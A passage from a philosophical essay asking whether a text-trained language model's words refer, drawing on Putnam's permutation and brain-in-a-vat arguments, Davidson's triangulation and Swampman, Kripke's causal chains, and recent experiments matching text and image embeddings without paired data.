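J(a) = π(I(a)) and J(F) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)}

Then J(a) is in J(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F), so "a is F" has the same truth value under both. Relations work the same way, with pairs of objects in place of single objects. Words like "not", "and" and "every" build longer sentences from these, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Three objects allow six such interpretations (counting the usual one), and ten allow 3,628,800. Putnam also showed how to permute the objects in every possible situation, so adding facts about what would be true if things were different doesn't help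 fix what the words refer to.

Training on more text can't remove the difficulty, because the patterns in the text are the same whichever interpretation is correct. The inferences that connect "Peano" with other words are also the same, so conceptual role can't be all that makes "Peano" stand for Peano. It is absurd to interpret "mathematician" so that it applies to Madrid, but the relations among the words can't be the reason, because they are the same under that interpretation.

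The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose we know only that there are three things, and that the first has some relation to the second and the second has it to the third. Any three things fit this description. A coconut, a bear and a stick fit it because logicians count any set of pairs as a relation, including the set containing (coconut, bear) and (bear, stick). In general, if we know only that some relations on a collection have a certain structure, we know little more than how many things the collection contains.

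Putnam starts with the correct interpretation and finds rivals that use the same objects, while Newman shows that a given structure can be found in any large enough collection, even one of numbers alone. So the claim that a model's vectors share the structure of the world is nearly empty until someone specifies which relations in the world the vectors match, such as distance between cities or similarity between colours.

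### Natural candidates for reference

David Lewis replied to Putnam in the 1980s that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. Some properties are more *natural*, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Peano and Gödel, for example, have something in common that Gödel and Madrid do not. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines making our sentences true with assigning natural properties to our predicates. The permuted interpretation makes just as many sentences true, but it is worse because it assigns "mathematician" to a collection of things with little in common.

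Putnam thought that any such addition would be just more theory. If we add the sentence "'mathematician' refers to a natural property" to what we believe, he can reinterpret that sentence along with the rest. Lewis answered that the constraint is a fact about the world that limits what our words can refer to, whether or not anyone states or believes it.

On Lewis's view, the patterns in text together with the natural divisions in the world might be enough for a text-trained model's words to refer, since naturalness doesn't depend on the model's ability to perceive things. This resembles Guerzhoy's suggestion that the octopus could look for the simplest account of its messages, but Lewis relies on a feature of the world rather than a preference of the learner.

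This view requires some properties to be objectively more natural than others, regardless of anyone's language or interests, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Lewis also measured a property's naturalness by how simply one could define it in terms of the fundamental properties of physics. A definition of "city" or "postage stamp" in those terms would be extremely long, and it isn't obvious that it would be shorter than the definition for some unintended interpretation of the word.

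Naturalness also doesn't help when two things play exactly the same role. If a text says only that "Castor" and "Pollux" are electrons that repel each other, swapping what the two names stand for doesn't make any property less natural. In any case, Lewis concedes in his reply that relations among words do not fix reference without outside help.

### What an ideal learner could extract

The computer scientists Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to prove what a learner could get from text in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They start from unit tests like the one Michael described, and note that people can also use ordinary sentences to assert that two expressions stand for the same thing. They idealise this into an *assertion oracle*. The learner can choose any two expressions and any context, and the oracle returns whether the expressions have the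 same value there. No real model gets this much information, so a failure to learn meaning even with the oracle is stronger evidence of a limit on what can be learned from text.

Their standard of success is *emulation*. One program uses the oracle to turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

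Merrill and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Their method is simple but very slow. They go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each one has the same value as the target, and stop at the first that does. That string's position in the list becomes the target's representation. In a language of sums, if the search for "2+2" stops at "4", so does the search for "3+1", and the two expressions get the same representation.

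Without strong transparency, a finite number of questions to the oracle may not be enough to emulate a language. Merrill and colleagues prove this using a family of languages based on the programming language Python, in which an expression's value can change with its context. The languages differ in the value of a symbol M, which may be any natural number or infinity. No finite number of questions is enough to emulate every language in the family, because if M is greater than every number tried, it may be infinite or just very large.

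English is not strongly transparent, since the referents of words like "she" and "here" change with context. Merrill and colleagues expect English to be harder than code, if anything, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it. Their model leaves out the state of the world, so in it the referent of "the dog" could depend only on the surrounding text. An impossibility proof for a whole family of artificial languages also doesn't show that a learner would fail on most sentences people use.

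The positive theorem matters more for reference, because the learner finds out that "2+2" and "4" have the same value but not what that value is. If we exchanged the values 4 and 7 throughout the language, the oracle would give the same answers and the learner would build the same representations. Similarly, a perfect learner of English might discover that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same referent without its representations determining that the referent is Venus. The permutation argument therefore applies even when learning has gone as well as possible.

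Wu and colleagues, in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), tested whether language models behave as the theory suggests. They trained models on an artificial logic language, then removed its strong transparency while keeping everything else the same. The models became substantially worse at emulating meaning. This supports the view that context dependence makes meaning harder to learn from form, but it falls well short of showing that learning meaning this way is impossible.

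Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove a more optimistic result about entailment, the relation between two sentences when the first can't be true unless the second is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, they show how to recover entailment from a model's probabilities under two assumptions. The model must have learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and the text must come from speakers who follow Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which means they try to be informative and avoid saying more than they need to. After saying "Peano was born in Italy", for example, such speakers have no reason to add "Peano was born in Europe".

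The test compares this redundancy with plain repetition. Write p(x, y) for the probability of a text that consists of x and then y, and p(x, end) for that of a text that stops after x. The score is

log [p(x, y) / p(x, end)] − log [p(y, y) / p(y, end)]

The second term measures how likely a speaker is to say y again right after saying it, when it adds no information. If x entails y, then y also adds no information after x, so the score is zero.

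Real writers, however, repeat themselves, explain, and draw conclusions that a careful reader could have drawn alone. A follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), tried a similar test on the probabilities of real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted, apparently because people write redundant sentences more often than the theory allows. So text does contain information about entailment, though not quite for the reason given in the proof. Putnam's argument would still apply to a model that learned every entailment in English, because an interpretation that preserves truth values in every possible situation also preserves entailments.

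### Matching words with pictures

In Putnam's argument, the meanings of the predicates change along with what the names refer to. If the predicates have to keep their usual meanings, most permutations change which sentences are true. For example, if "was born after" keeps its meaning, the permuted names would turn "Gödel was born after Peano" into the claim that Madrid was born after Gödel. So if something outside the text fixes the relevant relations, there might be only one good way to pair the words with things. Researchers have tested this using similarity between images as the fixed relation.

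The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation of reality. If they do, a language model's vector for "cat" should be closer to its vector for "dog" than to its vector for "airplane", and a vision model's vectors for pictures of these things should show the same pattern. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) asked whether one could use such patterns to match words with images without being given any correct pairs.

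For each class of object, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for several short phrases. They computed the distances between all the classes separately on each side. Then they searched for the permutation π that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

minimise Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Y_π(i)π(j))

Here Xᵢⱼ is the distance between image classes i and j, Y contains the distances between the words for the classes, and l measures how much two distances differ. With ten classes, a random permutation gets 10% of the pairs right on average. The best results were 80% on one set of ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 100% on another (CINIC-10). Both came from DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions.

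The method did less well with more classes. Accuracy could remain high for sets of up to about 40, but Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to select sets whose distances agreed well. Their results therefore show that some large sets can be matched, but not that a typical one can. The researchers also point to problems that a better search wouldn't solve. Some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", have no characteristic picture, and distances can't distinguish two classes that play symmetrical roles, as with Castor and Pollux.

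Translating between two text models is easier. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took pairs of models that turn a passage of text into a vector, and gave each model in a pair a different set of a million passages. Their program, vec2vec, learned to translate vectors from one model's space to the other's without seeing both models' vectors for the same passage. For new passages of the same kind, it picked the right vector out of 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time. On medical records, its accuracy fell as low as 1% for some pairs of models. When translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts.

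These successes show little about reference, because they match text with text. Two models could relate words to each other in exactly the same way and both still face Putnam's problem in full. Matching text with images is a more relevant test, and vec2vec does hardly better than chance at it.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, matched individual images and captions with a method called GeoWarP. It groups each set of vectors into 30 clusters, pairs the clusters whose arrangements agree best, and then repeatedly improves the match and the rotation that takes one space to the other. The images and captions came from separate halves of a collection, so no image had its own caption in the training material. GeoWarP's error is the share of captions it ranks above the correct one. This averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, compared with 0.5 for guessing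 and 0.0006 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. GeoWarP still worked when the images came from one dataset and the captions from another, with an average error of 0.236.

The study included Qwen3-8B, a language model that generates text in the usual way. Without any image-text pairs, its vectors were good enough to classify 79.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is strong evidence that text can carry information about how things look. However, the method found the right kind of scene or object much more reliably than the right caption. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether a match will succeed. And their captions describe pictures, unlike most text on the web.

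Other studies from 2026 give mixed results on how much structure the two kinds of model share. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that Huh and colleagues' original measure, which used 1,024 pairs of texts and images, captured only coarse similarity. Better language models and richer captions did not produce agreement in detail. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected for the effects of model size and found that much of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared, while agreement about which items are near neighbours remained strong. The two findings may be compatible, because an item's nearest neighbours in a small sample may be only broadly similar to it. As Koepke and colleagues enlarged the sample, they had to count more items as neighbours to keep the agreement from collapsing.

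How a text model is trained may also matter. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun prove that the averages and correlations within two unpaired sets of vectors are not enough to find the rotation between them, so a method must use finer details of their shape, as GeoWarP does. When they trained text models on the same captions, the models trained to predict vectors matched images well, but those trained to predict the next token failed in half the runs. Qwen3-8B also learned by predicting tokens, so the failure is presumably not inevitable.

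The most accurate matches so far come from combining models. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran GeoWarP five times on each of 21 pairs of models. In 68 of the 105 runs, the error was above 0.05, which they counted as a failure. When they pooled the vectors from all the vision models, did the same for the text models, and matched the two pools, there were no failures and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. A rotation fitted with the correct pairs had an error of 0.004.

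Pooling did not help with X-rays and other medical images, or with molecules and their descriptions. The error stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing. Better matches were possible, since a rotation fitted with the correct pairs reduced the error to 0.15 for the medical images and 0.056 for the molecules. But the wrong matches scored higher on the method's own measure of fit than the ones fitted with the correct pairs.

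### Why a match need not make the words refer

If a future method could pair every word for a visible thing with the right images, without any example pairs, would this show that relations among words fix what those words refer to?

The medical images suggest that fitting the structure best is not what makes words refer to things. If it were, the best-fitting match would be correct by definition. But Yin and colleagues call some of the best-fitting matches wrong, and they are clearly right. Nobody would conclude from such a match that a caption about a broken rib was really about someone's lungs. A defender could reply that these experiments compare only similarities between vectors, and that the full conceptual roles of the words might fit only the right images. Perhaps they would, but we would judge whether the images were right by checking them against what the words already referred to.

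A match in structure also isn't enough for reference, because unrelated things can have the same structure. Ten runners ranked by finishing time have the same structure as ten mountains ranked by height, but the runners' names don't stand for the mountains. Such coincidences are much less likely when the structure is richer. If text about dogs shares a detailed structure with pictures of dogs, there is probably a reason, and the obvious one is that its writers had seen dogs and were writing about them. In that case, the words were already about dogs before anyone compared the structures.

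In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script used in Bronze Age Greece, largely by studying patterns among its signs, with some help from guesses about the names of Cretan towns. He worked out how the signs sounded and found that the language was an early form of Greek, so scholars could read its words for things like shepherds and bronze. Those words already stood for shepherds and bronze before he deciphered them, and would have even if he had failed.

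The match is also with a vision model's vectors, not with the things in the pictures. If the vector for a picture of a dog is about a dog, this is presumably because a dog was in front of the camera, not because of how the vector relates to other vectors. The experimenters also choose which relations to compare. In effect, they exclude by hand the reinterpretations that cause Putnam's problem, which Lewis hoped natural properties would rule out.

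Someone who believes in conceptual roles can accept all this by saying that a word's relations give it one kind of meaning and something else gives it a referent. "Postage stamp" in a model's output might then be meaningful in Piantadosi and Hill's sense even if it doesn't refer to stamps.

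## Putnam and Davidson on why words need causes in the world

If relations among words don't give "postage stamp" its referent, perhaps stamps themselves do, through their effects on the people who use the term. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson both thought that reference depends on such causes, though they had different causes in mind. They applied the idea to computers that can hold a conversation, decades before ChatGPT.

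### Brains in a vat and conversing machines

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines that every conscious creature is, and has always been, a brain in a vat. Automatic machinery sends signals to the brains' nerve endings, giving them a shared hallucination of an ordinary world. Nobody built the machinery; it just happens to exist. The brains have experiences like ours and think in sentences like ours, such as "There is a tree in front of me".

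Putnam denies that the word "tree", as the brains in a vat use it, refers to trees. In his view, nobody can refer to trees without some causal contact with them, or with other things that could be used to describe them, and the brains have had neither. He suggests that their word may refer to the hallucinated trees, to the electrical signals behind the hallucination, or to whatever in the program produces those signals. Their word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats either, so a brain that thinks "I am a brain in a vat" is wrong. Putnam concludes that we can't be brains in a vat of this kind. That conclusion is controversial, but one can reject it and still accept what he says about the word "tree".

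The machinery's accidental origin matters because, if people who had seen trees had written its program, a causal route would lead from trees, through the programmers, to the brains' word "tree". Language models are more like the case with programmers, since people who had seen trees wrote much of their training text.

Putnam considers a route of this sort for machines. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Putnam imagines a computer that can do nothing except take this test. It talks beautifully about the countryside of New England, but it has no eyes or limbs and could not recognise an apple placed in front of it. If we connected two such machines, they would go on exchanging messages about apples even if every apple in the world vanished. Such a machine was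 science fiction in 1981, but language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test, according to Millière's (2026) survey of philosophical disputes about them.

According to Putnam, the machines lack two kinds of rules that people have. *Language entry rules* take us from experience to words, as when we see an apple and say "I see an apple". *Language exit rules* take us from words to action, as when we say "I'm going to buy some apples" and then buy some. The machines' rules only take them from sentences to more sentences. Putnam grants that the programmers' knowledge of apples gives the machines a causal connection with apples, but he thinks it is far too weak for reference, mainly because the machines would produce the same sentences even if apples no longer existed. He compares their talk of apples to a picture of Winston Churchill that an ant has traced in the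 sand by accident.

But people can refer to things whose disappearance would not affect what they say. Peano died in 1932, and Luke's message about him would have been the same if Peano had died ten years earlier. Luke has no entry rule for "Peano", and nobody alive has one for "dodo". Putnam could reply that Luke has entry and exit rules for many other words, including "man" and "book", and can use those words to describe Peano. This seems a good reply, but it makes the requirement apply to a speaker's language as a whole. A text-trained model would still fail it, because it has no such rules for any word.

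The disappearance of apples would also have more effect on language models than on Putnam's machines. A model with fixed weights would be insensitive to the loss, but models trained some months later on what people wrote about it would generate statements that apples no longer exist. A sailor who has been out of contact since before the apples vanished is also insensitive to the loss, and her word "apple" still refers to apples. So Putnam's argument has to depend mainly on the missing rules.

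### Davidson's interrogator

In a 1990 essay, Davidson simplifies Turing's test so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. If the object gives sensible, well-informed answers in good English, Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident, and that somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But that knowledge might belong to a programmer who understood how the words relate to things and gave the machine only the connections between words. In that case, Davidson says, the interrogator is right to treat the answers as meaningful, but the machine doesn't mean anything by them.

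Davidson therefore denies that such a machine refers as a speaker does, or has thoughts about anything, but he allows that the words on the screen may refer. Putnam's comparison with the ant rules out even that. However, no programmer linked a chatbot's word "apple" to apples, so if anyone supplied the connection, it was the people who wrote the training text.

To find out whether the machine means anything, Davidson would let the interrogator watch it deal with objects that they can both observe. He adds that even this may not be enough, because the machine's past matters too. Davidson considers a man who has never seen a dog but has often seen "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but aren't. When the man first sees a dog, he says "That's a dog". Davidson thinks he is wrong, because his word "dog" applies to cogs. A computer with a camera might print "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks past,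 simply because someone programmed it to. It would have a kind of entry rule, but Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything.

Davidson has no general objection to thinking machines. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he says, he would change his mind about what people can be made of. But he thinks a machine would have to learn from causal dealings with the world, and that it couldn't have any beliefs without having a great many. A computer can report that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but Davidson denies that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Language models come much closer than the computers of 1990 to meeting the requirement of many beliefs, since they can answer almost any ordinary question about flights, Turin and Tuesdays. But models trained only on text have no more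 direct dealings with the world than those computers did.

Davidson holds that language as a whole must rest on words that people learned in the presence of the things themselves, which is close to Harnad's view. He doesn't require this of every word, since you can learn the word "moon" without having seen the moon. But a text-trained model has learned none of its words in the presence of the things themselves.

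*Davidson on Turing* (2005) objects that Davidson draws the wrong conclusion from this. Suppose John sees Bob, John's twin sees Bob's twin, and the two experiences are identical. John's concept is of Bob rather than his twin because Bob caused John's experience. So some thoughts require causal connections with their objects, but it doesn't follow that a machine without such connections can't think at all. *Davidson on Turing* leaves open whether it can. Perhaps a machine could reason about prime numbers, which don't cause anything, while having no thoughts about Bob. The objection seems right, but it gives little support to the claim that a text-trained model has thoughts about apples.

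### Swampman

Davidson's best-known story about the importance of the past comes from a 1987 essay on self-knowledge. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into a physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody notices the difference. Davidson maintains that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean "house" by the sound "house", because he never learned it in connection with houses. Davidson also says that Swampman has no thoughts at all.

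Some facts about people clearly depend on the past. An exact copy of a divorced man isn't divorced, since the copy has never been married, and he can't remember a wedding he didn't attend. So it is plausible that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, but much harder to believe that he has no thoughts at all. If he says he is thirsty, goes to the kitchen and fills a glass, the natural explanation is that he wants water.

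Davidson's own theory gives him a reason to accept this explanation. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, points out that we check which concepts someone has by looking at what they can do, not at how they came to be able to do it. Davidson held that an interpreter can work out what people mean and think from how they respond to their surroundings. An interpreter who knew everything about how Swampman was disposed to respond could presumably interpret him as soon as he existed, since he would respond just as Davidson would have. Davidson also wrote that he distrusts thought experiments about what we would say in circumstances that never arise, and Swampman is a clear example of one.

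Davidson qualifies this verdict in a footnote, allowing that Swampman could come to have thoughts, given time to build up a causal history. He doesn't say how much time. If eating one apple is enough for a thought about apples, the requirement is easy to meet.

A text-trained model can't do anything with apples, while Swampman can pick one up and eat it. But the model's use of the word "apple" results from an enormous amount of writing by people who had eaten apples, and nothing in Swampman's past explains his use of it. So you can't infer that the model refers just because you think Swampman does. A closer parallel to Swampman would be an accidental duplicate of a trained model. Samuel Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* calls this a "swamp-LLM" and distinguishes it from a model that owes its abilities to human writing.

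### Choosing among the causes

If what a word refers to depends on what causes people to use it, we need to say which cause matters, because every use has many. When a dog learns to salivate at the sound of a bell, we say it is responding to the bell, but we could also say it is responding to the vibrating air beside its ears or to the activity of its own nerves. These nearer causes are more reliable, because a recording that produced the same vibrations would make the dog salivate without any bell. The same problem arises for a child who says "table" when she sees one. She might be responding to the table, to what happens at the surface of her eyes, or, in an example from *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, to electromagnetic radiation two metres in front of her. Her response also has more distant causes, such as whatever produced the table.

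Davidson's solution is to add a second person. An adult teaching the child finds tables similar to one another, and also finds the child's attempts to say "table" similar, so he rewards her when she says the word in the presence of a table. If we trace each person's response back through its causes, the two lines meet at the table. Neither person's nerves are a cause of what the other sees. Davidson calls this *triangulation*, after the method of locating a distant point by sighting it from both ends of a line of known length.

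According to Davidson, if no second creature, such as the adult, were responding to the child, there would be no fact about what the child is responding to. Triangulation isn't enough for thought, though. Some monkeys have separate alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and the others react appropriately, but Davidson doesn't credit them with beliefs. He thinks that a believer must understand that a belief can be wrong, and that this understanding comes from communicating with others whose reactions sometimes differ from one's own.

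Ludwig doubts that a second person narrows down the causes enough. Suppose two people watching the news on television cry out at the same moment. The picture on the screen causes both cries, but so do the electron beam behind it (on an old set), the signal from the studio and the event that the cameras filmed. When two people respond to a cow, whatever caused the cow is likewise a common cause of their responses. Ludwig concludes that triangulation helps only minimally. Davidson also says that the relevant causes are those that people naturally group together, and we group cows much more easily than the causes of cows. But then we pick out the relevant cause largely through our shared sense of similarity, and it is less clear why we need the second person.

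Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, answers Ludwig's doubts by presenting Davidson as a non-reductionist, who doesn't try to explain meaning entirely in terms of facts that don't involve it. This reading partly weakens Ludwig's objection, which rests on the assumption that physical causes alone must pick out the cow. But it also makes the theory less useful for deciding about a machine, because we would need to know whether the machine was communicating before we could tell what it was communicating about.

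### From "apple" back to apples

Suppose a text-trained model prints "Apples turn brown when you cut them". The immediate causes are the user's message and the model's weights. The weights came from training on text that people wrote. Some of those people had watched apples turn brown, while others had only read about it. Further back are the apples, the trees they grew on, and the wild ancestors of those trees in Central Asia. What makes the model's word "apple" refer to apples and not to one of its other causes?

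An intermediate link in a causal chain isn't automatically what a response is about. This applies to the text a model receives, even though the model would print the same sentence from the same text whatever happened to the apples. With the same signals in your optic nerves, you would say "apple" whatever was in front of you, and your word still refers to apples and not to nerve signals. Similarly, Ludwig's television viewers may be crying out at an earthquake on the other side of the world, even though the nearest thing they share is a screen.

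A better reason for stopping at the text is that pretraining corrects the model only when it fails to match the text. If a document says that Peano proved incompleteness, a model that puts a high probability on "Gödel" is penalized, although Gödel is the right answer. By contrast, when a child calls a chair a table, an adult who can see the chair corrects her, so the correction depends on the object itself. Later training on people's preferences might be different, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that such training gives a model's internal states functions that involve the world.

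There is also a good reason to trace the causes of what people write about apples back to the apples themselves. Cooks, botanists and children all write that apples have cores and grow on trees, and the obvious explanation for their agreement is that they have all encountered apples. Tracing the causes of what thousands of people write is a bit like triangulating with thousands of observers, and many of the lines meet at apples. Some don't, since writers who mention the poisoned apple in *Snow White* have an earlier text in common but no real apple. Nearly everyone who writes about Peano today learned about him from books, which go back to people who knew him.

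This convergence is good evidence about what the writers refer to, but the model isn't one of the writers. It would refer to apples for the same reason only if the writers' connection with apples passed to it. Davidson would not assume that it does, because he denied that a speaker's words must mean whatever they mean in her community. He thought a speaker depends on other people mainly because she must be able to make herself understood by them.

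### Talking with someone who can see the apple

Conversation might give a chatbot a more direct part in a triangle. Suppose Ana has an apple with a soft brown patch and asks a text-only chatbot whether she can eat it. The chatbot replies with a question about mould. Ana cuts the apple open, finds none and types that in, and the chatbot's next reply is that she should cut out the patch and eat the rest. Each responds to the other, and the apple affects the chatbot's advice, which would have been different if Ana had found mould.

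However, the chatbot's only connection with this apple is through Ana. If she types "pear" by mistake, the chatbot will talk about a pear. Davidson's adult and child each have their own view of the table, so each can notice when the other's response doesn't fit. The chatbot can do this only in a limited way. If Ana says her apple has a large stone in the middle, it may suggest that the fruit is a peach, because its training text describes what other people found inside apples. So in a sense it has some independent evidence about apples in general, but it has none about the fruit on Ana's table.

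The nearest shared cause of what Ana and the chatbot say is the text in the chat window. In some conversations they are talking about that text. When Ana pastes in a paragraph and asks for comments, both respond to the paragraph, and each can correct the other's mistakes about it. By Davidson's standard, the chatbot's phrase "your second sentence" then has a much better claim to refer than "your apple" does. So triangulation may allow a text-trained model to talk about text before anything else.

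People often refer to things they know only from someone else's description. A nurse on a telephone helpline can talk about a caller's rash without seeing it. Davidson can explain this by saying that she learned words like "skin" and "red" among people who could see the same things she could. The chatbot learned no words this way, but neither did Izzy in his sensory deprivation chamber. Davidson would apparently have to deny that Izzy refers to Peano, or even to the chamber when he writes "Get me out of here!" If that is wrong, as most people would probably say, then Davidson's requirement is too strong.

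Izzy's case doesn't show that the chatbot refers, because people could answer him while he was learning his words. The chatbot can't learn from Ana in the same way, since its weights don't change while it talks. If Ana corrects it today, it may make the same mistake with someone else tomorrow, unless its developers use her conversation in later training. So it matters whether a model has only learned to predict text or has also trained on people's reactions. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, treats these two kinds of model separately when he sorts the debate into five standard positions, which also differ over whether reference comes from causes inside or outside the system.

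Wheeler applies triangulation more favourably, suggesting that the statistics of human writing can take the interpreter's place in the triangle and give the model a virtual shared world. But an interpreter can look at an apple and notice that the model has made a mistake about it, which statistics can't do. It is also unclear how a virtual world would help show that the model's words are about this one. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* denies that language models create closed worlds of their own. It draws on another of Davidson's arguments, against the idea that different minds could organise experience into entirely different worlds. If that is right, whatever meaning the models' words have must come from the world that people share.

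Both Putnam and Davidson look for a connection between apples and the machine itself. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a text-trained model may not need one, because its input consists of words with histories, not bare shapes. The history of "apple" already leads back to apples, whether or not the model can detect this.

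## Reference inherited from earlier speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply depends on a change in how philosophers think about names. For much of the twentieth century, many of them believed that a name refers to whatever fits a description the speaker associates with it, a view called the *description theory*. On this view, if you think of Aristotle as the man who taught Alexander the Great, your word "Aristotle" refers to whoever taught Alexander.

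The description theory explains how people can talk about things that are out of reach. As the lecture notes *Kripke's attack on descriptivism* point out, nobody flew to Hesperus and put a label on it, but people who have never seen the planet can still use its name. According to the theory, all they need is a suitable description. This would not help a text-trained model much, though. It has plenty of descriptions, but the words in them need referents too, and relations among words don't seem to provide any.

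### Kripke's case against descriptions

Saul Kripke attacked the theory that a name means the same as a description in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that if "Aristotle" meant "the man who taught Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be trivially true, like "the man who taught Alexander taught Alexander". But historians could discover that Aristotle never taught Alexander.

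Kripke's other examples involve ignorance and error. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description fits plenty of other people, but someone who asks when Feynman died is still asking about Feynman. Kripke also imagined that Gödel had stolen the incompleteness proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. If "Gödel" meant "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", people who knew nothing else about Gödel would have been talking about Schmidt. But it seems clear that they would have been talking about Gödel and giving him credit he didn't deserve. Kripke thought something similar had really happened with Peano, whom most people know only for axioms of arithmetic that Richard Dedekind had found first.

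A description theorist could choose the descriptions more carefully. One option, which Holton (2005) lists in a handout on Kripke, is "the person called 'Aristotle'". Mandelkern and Linzen adapt one of Kripke's replies. Suppose the contemporaries of Peano and Gödel had called both men "Georg Kreisel", and the names "Peano" and "Gödel" came later. Luke would still refer to Peano. The description "the person people now call 'Peano'" avoids this difficulty, but it explains how Luke refers to Peano by assuming that other people already do, so it can't explain how the whole community does.

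Kripke suggested a different picture. Peano's parents name their baby, in what Kripke calls an initial *baptism*. They talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on to others, until Luke reads it in an article. Luke's word refers to Peano because this chain leads back to Peano, whatever Luke believes about him. A baptism can use a description, as when an astronomer names whatever planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but people who learn the name later don't have to know the description.

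Kripke added a condition on each link in the chain. Someone who learns a name must have a *reference-preserving intention*, which is an intention to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. This condition explains why someone who likes the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024), Kripke hesitated to call this account a theory. Mandelkern and Linzen treat the single baptism as an idealisation, because many words have complicated origins.

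### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of things. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), he imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ. The people there speak what sounds exactly like English, and they call this liquid "water". Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But people on Earth were talking about H₂O, and people on Twin Earth about XYZ.

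Mandelkern and Linzen argue that "water" stood for H₂O even before chemists analysed it, because the chemists discovered what water was and did not change the word's meaning. The difference between the two words must then come from the liquids that people had been using them to talk about.

Suppose we train one model on everything people on Earth wrote before they knew any chemistry, and another on the corresponding writing from Twin Earth. The two collections of text could match letter for letter, and the models could end up with exactly the same weights. If the Twin Earth example applies to language models, their words "water" would still refer to different liquids. We could not tell which liquid each word referred to by examining the models' internal states, because those states would be the same. History would therefore determine what the words refer to, which relations among words cannot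 do, according to Putnam's permutation argument.

Putnam also used himself as an example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and nothing he believed about either tree distinguished it from the other. If someone like him points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they are mistaken, so their word "beech" must already stand for beeches. Putnam explained this by *deference*, in which ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever the experts use it for. He called this a division of linguistic labour.

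A word's history and its users' deference to experts usually connect it to the same thing, but only deference depends on how the user behaves, since it involves being willing to accept correction. A text-trained model clearly receives words that have histories, but it is less clear that it defers to anyone.

Kripke and Putnam both defend *externalism about reference*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's mind. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer's remark to the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now" indicates how widely philosophers have come to accept the view, though it is an exaggeration, since internalists like Baggio and Murphy still reject externalism.

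### "Madagascar"

A chain of uses doesn't always preserve what a name refers to. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave an example in 1973. "Madagascar" seems to have begun as a corrupted version of a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island, and others followed him. He presumably intended to use the name for whatever the sailors used it for, so he satisfied Kripke's condition. The chain leads back to the mainland, but "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

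Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. That information can be wrong about its source. On this view, "Madagascar" refers to the island because people since Marco Polo's time have gathered a great deal of information from the island and attached it to the name. In Luke's case, we would have to consider what the whole community associates with "Peano", because Luke's only belief about Peano comes from something Gödel did.

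The example poses no special difficulty for language models. Nearly every use of "Madagascar" in a model's training text comes from after the change, so the model could inherit the name's present reference just as a child does. But the example does show that a word doesn't refer to a thing merely because its history leads back to that thing. Mandelkern and Linzen require the right kind of causal chain, and they mention Evans's approach as an alternative to Kripke's, but they don't settle exactly which chains qualify.

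### What the argument claims

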